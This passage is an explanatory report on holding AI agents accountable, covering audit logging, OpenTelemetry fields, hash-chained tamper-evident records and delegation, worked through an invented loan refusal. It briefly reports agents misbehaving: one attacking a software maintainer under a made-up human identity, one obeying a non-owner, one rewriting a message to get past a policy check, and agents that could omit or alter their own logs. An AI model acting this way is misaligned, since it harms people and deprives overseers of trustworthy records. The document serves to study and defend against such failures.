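# Accountability for AI agent decisions: tracing actions to models, prompts and data, and reviewing disputed cases

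## What accountability for an AI agent's decision requires

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, update records and draft letters. Accountability for an agent's decision concerns who has to explain an action after it has affected someone, to whom, on what evidence, and what follows if the explanation is poor. The records and methods for tracing a fault come from software engineering, and the idea of one party answering to another comes from law and the study of government.

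### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes, but most current agents have similar parts. A language model at the centre takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a database or post a letter by itself, so an ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a wrapper, does that work.

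At each step the wrapper assembles the context, which is everything the model receives when it chooses an action. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the organisation that uses the agent), the user's request, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text, which may name a tool (another program the agent can use, such as a search function or a payment service) and its inputs. If the agent has permission, the wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the wrapper stops it. The ordered record of one run is called a trace.

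Many agents also have a memory, which stores information from earlier runs. Some have sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools. A supervising agent may call the sub-agents as tools, or they may run in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as input. A component is any part with its own task, such as a retriever that finds documents or a checker that inspects drafts.

This design allows an error in one step to affect later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent whose model makes up a stock figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. Each later step may have been reasonable given the input it received. An agent can also call a tool that does not exist, call the wrong tool, or call the right one with the wrong input. These failures can look identical to the person affected.

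### An invented loan refusal

In a hypothetical case, a lender in the European Union uses an agent to process loan applications, and the agent refuses one of them in seven steps.

1. The agent reads the application.
2. It fetches an income figure from a data bureau.
3. It retrieves a lending policy that a newer version has replaced.
4. It drafts a refusal.
5. A checking component, whose task is to confirm the policy version, passes the draft.
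6. A person who sees only the letter approves it. The log omits that person's name.
7. The letter goes out and the agent closes the file.

An outside provider serves the model and had upgraded it nine days earlier. The lender had also just revised the system prompt. The refusal may therefore have resulted from the new model, the new prompt or the old policy document, or from two of them together. The lender might also have refused this applicant whichever model, prompt and policy it had used.

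Banks already run similar systems. IMDA describes an agent system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank in the OCBC group, that reads tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and drafts a memo on the source of a client's wealth. It makes no credit decisions, and staff review its work at several points, including just after the agents have assessed the income documents. At the invented lender, the human check comes at the end, and the reviewer receives the letter without the material behind it.

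### Many contributors to one action

At least three organisations had a part in the hypothetical loan refusal: the lender, the model provider and the data bureau. A fourth firm might have built the checking component. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) and end users, and one company can fill several of these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipient, who experiences the system's action without having helped produce it. The loan applicant is a recipient. According to the same work, nobody along the chain can see the whole system.

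*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Most of the companies selling agents therefore depended on a model that another company had trained. One of the products, HubSpot's Breeze, lets business customers assemble their own agents from templates. The index describes the result as a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The index relies on public information and leaves out specialised agents, such as a lender's system like the invented one, but it is still good evidence that control over agents on the market is ordinarily divided.

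### The actor and the forum

Much research on AI accountability takes its central definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Bovens (2007). Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union officials were accountable at all, and complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions. The paper defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

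Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but can be very effective in getting people redress.

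Under this definition, publishing information is not accountability, because no particular body has to examine it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The study matched 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI to the companies' filings with the US securities regulator before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. When a company listed the risk both before and after, the relevant passage usually stayed the same or changed without adding anything about the risk.

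These filings do have a forum, and companies can be liable for misstatements in them, but that forum exists to protect investors and has no place for the people the systems harmed. The figures therefore suggest that companies disclose to whoever can penalize them. They do not show that disclosure achieves nothing, and Allmendinger and colleagues themselves point to US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

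Bovens's definition also shows why accountability requires both tracing and independent review. Tracing an agent's action supplies the explanation, and a review board supplies the forum. The board can take any legal form but must be separate from those who built or run the agent. If the invented lender kept a perfect trace but faced no board, it would have a full explanation that the applicant could not test or act on. A board could summon the lender and ask why the agent refused the loan, but without a trace it could not check the answer.

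*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the forum is weak. It covers 43 disputes in which affected people, workers, campaigners or regulators challenged those responsible for AI systems. Some organisations denied responsibility or played down the harm. Others defended the algorithm, restricted the ways of challenging it, hid its workings, or delayed and then conceded a little. Because Pi and colleagues chose prominent, well-documented disputes, their study shows the range of responses but cannot show how common each one is. Public pressure sometimes succeeds even when the forum is weak. Students in the UK forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels, the school-leaving examinations, although withdrawing a system does not establish whether any individual student's grade was right.

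### Finding someone who can answer

Forums have long struggled to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, a difficulty political scientists call the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways round it. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to what that individual did. The choice determines how much tracing the forum needs. If the loan applicant pursues the lender as a company, nobody has to know which employee approved the letter. Bovens considers individual accountability the most adequate morally, but the missing name at step 6 is a serious obstacle to it. Bovens was also writing about the officials of a single body. The people who contribute to an agent's conduct may belong to several companies, so a forum that wants to hold the organisation to account would first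 have to decide which one.

An AI agent is itself a poor candidate for being held accountable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system lacks the capacities accountability requires, since nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse. The paper also claims that some arrangements of people, institutions and software make accountability impossible. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. An OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after the maintainer rejected its contribution. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues looked for 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17.

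They applied their own checklist to a single case, chosen because it was striking, so the 17 is weak evidence about ordinary deployments. They also accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more cautious view that duties already exist, scattered across sectors and roles, but are hard to apply across a chain of suppliers. This seems to describe the invented loan case better, since the applicant at least knows which lender sent the letter.

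### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the aim, and a system achieves it when an auditor can tell whether the system kept to policy and who or what was responsible for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

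A company can order an audit after a complaint arrives, but by then it is too late to make the original run auditable. In the invented case, an auditor cannot identify the approver from the log because it does not include the name. Ordinary monitoring does not guarantee auditability. A dashboard of prompts and tool names may help engineers keep a service running but contain no approvals and have no protection against later editing. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, which cover the actions, their context, the rules, the chain of responsibility and the integrity of the record.

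Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows from their definition of accountability, which depends on what an auditor can find out, but less obviously from Bovens's, which depends on who has to answer. With hardly any record, a forum could still call the invented lender to account for refusing the loan, and could treat the poor record as a failing in its own right, but it could not establish why the agent refused. The framework is still a proposal, since they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

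### Four separate questions

Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that has emailed someone information it should not have disclosed, and they ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. "Responsible" here can mean either causing the disclosure or having to answer for it. A definition by the political scientist Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, also lists establishing facts and applying standards separately but combines causality and responsibility in one phrase. For agents, it helps to separate these two, which gives four questions: what happened, whether it complied with policy, what caused it, and who has to answer for it.

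Answering *what happened* requires a record of which steps ran, in what order, and with what inputs and results. For the invented refusal, most of this is available except the name at step 6, but even a complete record would not explain the refusal.

To find what caused the decision, reviewers have to ask whether the outcome would have changed if something had been different. The old policy was in the context when the model drafted the letter, but it made no difference if the old and new versions treat this applicant alike. The model upgrade and the prompt revision came so close together that reviewers could not tell from a later rise in refusals which one had caused it.

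Whether a decision broke a rule is a separate question from what caused it. Using an outdated policy may violate the lender's own procedures even if the current policy leads to the same refusal. The revised prompt may have caused the refusal without breaking any rule. Sometimes the record is not enough to determine whether a rule was broken, and Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a result distinct from both compliance and violation. For example, if the lender's rules allowed only certain employees to approve refusals, the log would not show whether one of them had approved this one.

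Law, contracts and job descriptions determine who must answer for an agent's decision, usually before anything has gone wrong. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers.

People most often confuse cause with answerability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses an agent that carried out a request from someone other than its owner, and asks whether the fault lay with the requester, the agent, the developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, or the provider whose training left it open to this kind of escalation. All four may have contributed causally, but that does not settle which of them owes anyone an explanation.

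*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that in software of this kind the model only recommends, so responsibility for accepting the recommendation and activating the tools lies with the agent's wrapper. In the invented case, this rule would suggest that the lender is responsible, assuming it runs the wrapper. The rule would not show whether the provider's upgrade had changed the outcome. The applicant may be satisfied if the lender has to answer for the refusal and can reverse it. The lender also needs to know the cause, because other applications may be going through the same seven steps.

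## Deciding what to record

Designers decide what an agent's log will record before anyone disputes a decision, and reviewers later have to work with those records. Designers can list the questions a reviewer is likely to ask, then identify the data needed to answer each one. In the hypothetical loan case, a reviewer will probably ask which version of the lending policy the agent retrieved, what the checking component compared it with, which model wrote the draft and who approved the letter. If the log doesn't include the approver's name, it won't help with the last question, however many entries it has.

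### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor should be able to reach. They call it a verdict and write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under review, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain responsible, and σ is the protection that makes the record trustworthy. Each of their five conditions of auditability corresponds to one element of the verdict and has two metrics.

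*Action recoverability* uses two measures, the action coverage rate and record fidelity. Actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handing a task to another agent. The action coverage rate is the share of these actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action, averaged over those actions. If a log notes that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, the action is covered, but fidelity is too low for anyone to reconstruct what the agent looked up.

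*Lifecycle coverage* supplies c. A run has phases, such as retrieval, drafting, checking and approval. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who saw only a log of the final email could not tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the check. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that appear in the record. Because a missing phase may contain one step or a thousand, gap burden measures the total length of the missing phases, in steps or time. Both metrics assume that someone knows which phases took place. If a log has no approval entry, either nobody approved the action or the system failed to record the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

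*Policy checkability*, which supplies ν, applies to rules that software can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of these rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. Audit detection latency is the time from a violation until an auditor could establish it from the record. The framework leaves out rules that require judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. This is a large omission for a lender, because deciding whether a refusal letter gives a fair explanation also requires judgement.

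*Responsibility attribution* supplies r, the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person or agent that started the task. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the whole chain is recovered, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. If one agent hands a task to another, which then calls an outside service, a log of only that call shows which agent acted last but not who started the task.

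*Evidence integrity* supplies σ. Its first metric is a scale from 0, where someone can change an entry without detection, to 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries. Its second metric is how long verification takes. The other four conditions depend on integrity, since even a complete record proves little if the lender could have edited it.

A run counts as auditable when it meets a set of thresholds on these metrics. Nian and colleagues let each deployer choose the thresholds and give no guidance on what is good enough, so a company could choose thresholds that its existing logs already meet.

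### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Under the paper's Proposition 1, a rule is undecidable if one of its required fields is missing from the entries of all the steps that could supply those fields. This follows from the definition of decidability. An auditor can decide a rule only if the fields recovered from those steps together include every required field, and a field missing from every entry is also missing from the combined set.

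Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it has a practical consequence. If the log's format has no place for an approver's name, reviewers cannot tell from the log whether a rule about who may approve was followed, and adding more entries in the same format will not help.

The invented loan refusal shows that overall scores reveal little about such a gap. Suppose each of the seven actions requires six fields: the time, who or what acted, the input, the result, the version used and the authority for the action. The log then contains 41 of the 42 fields, or about 98%, and lacks only the approver's name at step 6.

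- Action coverage is 7 out of 7, or 100%.
- Record fidelity is 41/42, or about 97.6%, because six actions have all their fields and the approval has five of six.
- Attribution completeness is at most 6/7, or about 85.7%, because the chain for the approval lacks its first link.
- If the lender has eight rules for refusals, one of which allows only certain employees to approve them, the decidability rate is 7/8, or 87.5%.

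Another of the eight rules might require the agent to use the current lending policy. The log records which version the agent retrieved at step 3, so reviewers can check that rule and will find a violation, but they cannot determine whether the approval was valid. The fidelity score would be the same 97.6% if the log were instead missing the time the agent opened the application, which may not matter to any rule. Lenders should therefore check whether the log format records what each rule requires, and not rely on an average.

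The proposition also depends on a strict meaning of "required". Suppose a senior employee must approve each refusal within two days, and the log doesn't name the approver. If the log shows that the approval came after five days, the lender broke the rule whoever the approver was, although the paper's definition would make the rule undecidable without the name. In this example, the missing name always prevents a finding of compliance.

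### The fields a reviewer needs

Many companies base their logs on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit about their own operation. Two of its documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, cover language models and agents. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call. The table compares the fields a reviewer needs with the conventions as they stood in April 2026. "Opt-in" fields stay empty unless a developer turns them on.

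| Field | Use to a reviewer | Treatment in the conventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run and step identifiers | Put entries in order and join them across systems | Conversation and tool-call identifiers, when available |
| Agent identity and version | Show which agent or sub-agent acted | Included when available |
| Person or agent who delegated the task | Trace authority back to its origin | None listed |
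| Exact model version | Reveal an upgrade | Separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded |
| System prompt and its revision | Show which instructions were in force | Text is opt-in |
| Decoding settings | Allow a repeat under the same conditions | Mostly recommended |
| Full context | Show everything the model received | Opt-in |
| Document versions | Separate current from superseded policies | Identifier of the data source |
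| Tool arguments and results | Show what the agent asked for and got back | Opt-in |
| Retries and blocked attempts | Reveal workarounds | Error type, when an operation fails |
| Approvals | Show who agreed to what | None listed |

A lender that installed standard monitoring and kept the default settings would record which model responded, which tools the agent used and how much text passed through. Its log would have good coverage but poor fidelity, because it would omit the income figure, the policy text and the draft letter.

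The two model fields matter because a customer can request a model by a general name and the provider chooses which version responds. In OpenTelemetry's example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4". The invented lender may have requested the same name before and after the upgrade nine days earlier. If so, only the response field would show the change, and only if the provider reported the version accurately.

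Decoding settings control how the model chooses each piece of text from the candidates it has scored. One of them, temperature, sets how random the choice is. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to return the same result but does not guarantee it.

The identifier of a data source would show that the lender's agent searched the policy library, but not that it retrieved a superseded policy. To show that, the log needs the document's version number or a stored copy. The entry for an approval should include what the approver had on screen. The person at step 6 saw only the letter, so an entry reading "approved", even with a name, could suggest that this person had checked the income figure and the policy.

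The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A company that adopts them now may have to rename fields later, and would have to add its own fields for approvals and delegation.

### Identity and delegation

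Recording which agent acted is difficult. An agent that logs in with an employee's password will appear in other systems' logs as that employee. A large task may also involve many sub-agents that exist for a few seconds each, so one permanent name for the whole system does not show which sub-agent acted.

Current proposals give the agent an identity of its own and a separate credential stating whom it acts for, what it may do and until when. Some would extend OAuth 2.0, the standard behind buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed signed tokens that carry this information in a form software can check. Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A token could show that the lender's credit department had authorised the agent to draft refusals, but not which policy the agent then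 used.

An identifier in a log is also unreliable if nobody verified it. A newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, mentions a security scan that found no authentication on any of roughly 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The newsletter reports the scan at second hand, so the figure is only a rough indication.

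The evidence is better on how agents identify themselves to websites. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website confirm their origin with a published key. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Identification affects the records of both parties to a request. If the data bureau in the loan case could tell which agent requested the income figure, its log would provide a check on the lender's.

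### Who approved the model and the prompt

A trace of the seven steps would not show why the lender was using that model and that prompt on that day, because other people had made those decisions earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a continuing record of such decisions, from the choice of a model through its training, evaluation and deployment, and of any later incidents.

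Software can generate some of the entries automatically. When engineers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), the training program notes the version of the dataset, the code, the settings and the test results. When they change a live system, the deployment software notes the new prompt template or decoding settings. People have to supply the rest, for which Ojewale and colleagues define three types of entry:

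- An *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model version.
- A *risk waiver* permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete or that the company holds a licence for the data.

Each entry records the person who made the decision, the reasons for it, the models or datasets it covers, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment. All entries share a small set of fields, including the time, the actor, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

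The paper uses the example of an invented bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which fine-tuned version was live, which prompt template it used, who had approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment software, configuration files and emails. With the proposed trail, investigators could retrieve every entry for that deployment around the date of the complaint. They would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice, because the trail records the order of events but not their causes.

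For the invented loan refusal, the trail should contain an entry for the revised system prompt and the approver's name. The model upgrade is harder to trace because the provider made it and keeps the records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. The lender could then link its records to the upgrade without seeing anything confidential. The provider would have to agree to this, probably in the contract.

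Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the life of a model but omits what an agent does during a run, such as tool calls, retries and handovers between agents. The objection is fair, but the two kinds of record can be linked. If each run's trace carries the deployment's identifier, a reviewer can go from the refusal to the prompt in force and from there to the person who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source version that records training, live requests and human decisions in one log. This shows that such a trail is feasible, but they leave the question of how developers and auditors would use it in practice to future research.

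### What developers record now

Public documentation suggests that practice varies widely. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they studied give users detailed action traces and visible reasoning. Six more summarize the reasoning but do not show detailed tool traces. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the documentation does not make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. Developers may keep fuller logs internally, but customers and outside reviewers would have trouble requesting logs that the documentation does not mention.

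Nian and colleagues instead examined the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, using a tool that analyzes code without running it. The tool reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

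The scan measured security, which is only indirectly related to auditability, since a project could check every input and still log nothing. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of the OpenClaw platform, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, which is a reason for caution about any raw count. Nian and colleagues also built the tool themselves, and five of the six projects come from research papers published in 2023 or 2024. The findings are therefore very weak evidence about the logs of a lender's agent.

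### How much to record

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program some of them built that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a protected record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage, staff time and lost privacy, which these tests did not cover, are more serious obstacles.

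OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts, inputs and outputs by default, partly for privacy reasons. A complete log of a loan application, for example, would copy the applicant's income, and perhaps debts and family circumstances, into a system that engineers use for routine maintenance. For live systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and selective recording, but acknowledge that they have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

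*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, has four tiers, with more recording when more is at stake.

- Tier 0 keeps only basic security logs and a written justification for keeping so little. It suits low-stakes work that people check anyway, such as code that another programmer reviews.
- Tier 1 keeps prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, so that engineers can reproduce a problem in a test environment.
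- Tier 2 also has the agent write out its reasoning before each tool call, and suits regulated or customer-facing decisions.
- Tier 3 adds the full business and customer context and protection against tampering, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems.

A loan refusal belongs in at least Tier 2, and the law may require more logging. The written reasoning in Tier 2 is expensive because the model has to generate extra text at every step. The record may still be incomplete, because some providers hide their models' internal reasoning. Written reasoning is also limited as evidence. If the agent wrote that the applicant's income fell below a threshold, reviewers could compare that threshold with both versions of the policy, but they could not assume that it led the model to refuse.

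Cost is mainly an objection to storing content, since names, versions and identifiers take up almost no space. In the example of the invented lender, the rule is undecidable because a single name was not recorded. Storing documents need not be expensive either, because the lender can store each version of its policy once and refer to it in the record of every application decided under it.

There is still a case for keeping the full context of decisions that seriously affect people. Designers who work backwards from likely questions will miss some, and nobody can later recover a field that the system never captured. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of runs, and some shorten long messages, which could cut off the policy clause in dispute. Both practices are risky for the same reason. OpenTelemetry specifies that if a company has set up separate storage for content, the software should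 send content there whether or not the run is in the sample. The lender would need such a setting for every refusal, since it cannot know in advance which applicants will complain.

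## Keeping the record intact, private and available

A lender that stores the full context of every refusal may later want to change that file. The file also contains the finances of every applicant the lender has turned down. If one of them complains, the lender has to show that nobody edited the file afterwards, and it should have kept the contents from most of its own staff. Other companies will hold some of the records it needs.

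### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

Protecting the record from editing starts with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces a 64-character string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

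A hash stored beside an entry gives little protection by itself, because someone who edits the entry can recalculate the hash. Logging programs therefore chain the hashes, so that each one covers both its own entry and the hash before it. In the small open-source version that Ojewale and colleagues built, the hash of entry *n* is

h(n) = SHA-256(entry *n* + h(n−1)),

where the plus sign means joining the two texts. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash.

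Suppose the log of the invented loan refusal had only three entries. The hashes below are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Income figure received: €31,000 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Lending policy retrieved: version 6 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | Refusal drafted | a94f | 20d8 |

Version 7 was the current policy. After the applicant complains, an employee changes entry 2 to "version 7" to hide the mistake. An auditor then recalculates the hashes from the start. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives 5b03, which does not match the stored a94f. If the employee has also replaced a94f with 5b03, the check fails at entry 3, which now gives e6b2 instead of the stored 20d8.

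The employee could replace that hash too. The chain would then be consistent, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the entire table, and that only a copy of the latest hash kept outside the system would reveal the change.

Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. Whoever runs the log signs each entry, or the last hash in a batch, with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing the last hash covers the whole batch because that hash depends on every entry before it. An employee without the private key cannot re-sign an altered chain, but the lender has the key and could.

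An outsider has to hold a checkpoint to guard against the lender rewriting its own record. The lender sends the latest hash to the outsider at regular intervals, and the outsider records when it arrived. If the lender had sent 20d8 on the day of the refusal, a rewritten chain ending in e6b2 would not match. The outsider sees only the hash and learns nothing about the applicant.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, recommends a time-stamping authority for some systems, while *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold. Both protect the record because the lender cannot alter the outsider's copy, so a time-stamping service would probably be enough for most lenders. With either method, a lender that sends a checkpoint only once a day has up to a day to rewrite a new entry undetected.

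Sharif's document is a proposed standard format for agent logs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, lists it as an individual's draft and has not adopted it. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

### What a valid chain leaves open

A chain reveals later changes to an entry, but not events the software never logged or entries that were false from the start. At the invented lender, a chain would preserve an approval with no name, and it would also preserve "current policy confirmed" if the checking component had written that without comparing anything. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another draft, raises the same question of whether an agent's recorded output accurately represents what it did. The lender could still add the approver's name after the complaint, but only in a new entry with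 a new date, so reviewers could take the delay into account.

Entries deleted from the end of the log can also go undetected. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test in which the check caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed these deletions, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the example above, someone could delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two. A plain chain therefore doesn't support Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Sharif recommends a closing entry that states the number of entries. This helps only if an outsider knows that the closing entry exists, since someone could delete it along with the others.

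A crash or a faulty disk can also break the chain, so a break does not prove fraud. Sharif would require the operator to keep the broken chain with any recovered data, and to log an explanation of any gap caused by a crash. The hashes cannot restore the original text, so the lender also needs a second copy of the log. Sharif suggests one copy that staff can search and another that accepts new entries but no edits, preferably controlled by a compliance team or an outside auditor. Comparing the two every hour or day would reveal changes to either.

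An agent that keeps its own log could omit or alter records of its actions. Sharif's format assigns agents to five trust levels based on how strong the proof of their identity is. Agents at the two lowest levels may write their own entries, but Sharif recommends that a separate component write them for agents at the other three. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), also a draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, which prevents the agent from forging them. If the lender runs both the agent and the platform, however, the lender could still alter the record. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) therefore argues that an independent party should hold the evidence, because an operator can change any log it controls. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

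Writing a log entry before the agent acts can also reduce the risk of unlogged actions. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft requires an entry before the agent sends a message or changes a database, and a second entry afterwards. If the component that writes the first entry also releases the message, the message cannot go out unlogged unless the agent has another way to send it.

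### Four levels of integrity

The integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use has four levels:

- **Level 0, none.** Someone can change an entry without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only.** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed.** Signatures on entries or batches let an outsider verify them without relying on the original system.

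Only two of the surveyed approaches protected records against undetected tampering. The scale is useful for comparing techniques, but it doesn't account for who controls them. A lender that signs its log with its own key reaches Level 3 but could still rewrite and re-sign everything. It might find a Level 1 log harder to alter if an independent company ran it. Reviewers should therefore ask who holds the key and who holds the checkpoints, as well as what level the log has reached.

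### What protection costs

The best available figures on delay come from Aegis, the tool-call interceptor, which reaches Level 3 because it signs each record and adds it to a hash chain. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report in *AEGIS* a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the whole interception, including a trip to a separate server program, but give no separate figure for signing and chaining. They tested it on a local installation, so a lender whose server was in another building would probably see longer delays.

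Aegis flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a known form of attack. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 120 false alarms. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in another test, but Yuan and colleagues had chosen the attacks themselves from known techniques. None of their tests tried to alter the audit trail, so the paper is better evidence of how Aegis affects normal use than of how well its record resists tampering. Aegis also does not record calls that bypass it.

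Signing alone appears to take little time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, most of it spent verifying signatures. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign an entry, and 50 to 200 milliseconds to get an outside timestamp, so it makes sense to timestamp entries in batches. Sharif also estimates that an agent writing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, assuming the entries are short and leave out the documents and messages themselves.

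### Hashes in place of personal data

A complete record helps an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan, but harms them if it leaks. Sharif therefore bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, which instead holds hashes of them, of the tool inputs and of the agent's written reasoning. Staff who intervene should appear under a pseudonym or a role. The lender would therefore need a separate, protected list matching pseudonyms to names to identify the person who approved the refusal letter.

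Reviewers can use a logged hash to check a text that someone produces later. If the data bureau supplies a copy of the income report it sent, they can hash the copy and compare the result with the log. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original, but a mismatch is harder to interpret, because a copy with the same figures but a different date format would also give a different hash.

A hash cannot restore the report if every copy is gone. Replay means running a recorded decision again to see whether the outcome changes. It is impossible with a log of hashes alone, because there is no text to give the model. Like OpenTelemetry, Sharif permits companies to keep the raw data in a separate system, linked to the log by an entry number. The refusal can then be replayed only while the lender keeps that second system.

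Hashes can also reveal private data when the original value is short. Sharif states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, but this is true only of long, unpredictable texts. If a log held the hash of an income figure alone, someone with an ordinary computer could hash every whole number up to a million in about a second and look for the match. Combining the figure with a secret random value before hashing prevents this, provided the lender keeps that value safe for later checks. Elsewhere, Sharif's draft accepts that hashed entries may contain personal data that a company has to erase, which is the safer assumption.

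### Encryption, separate custody, redaction and deletion
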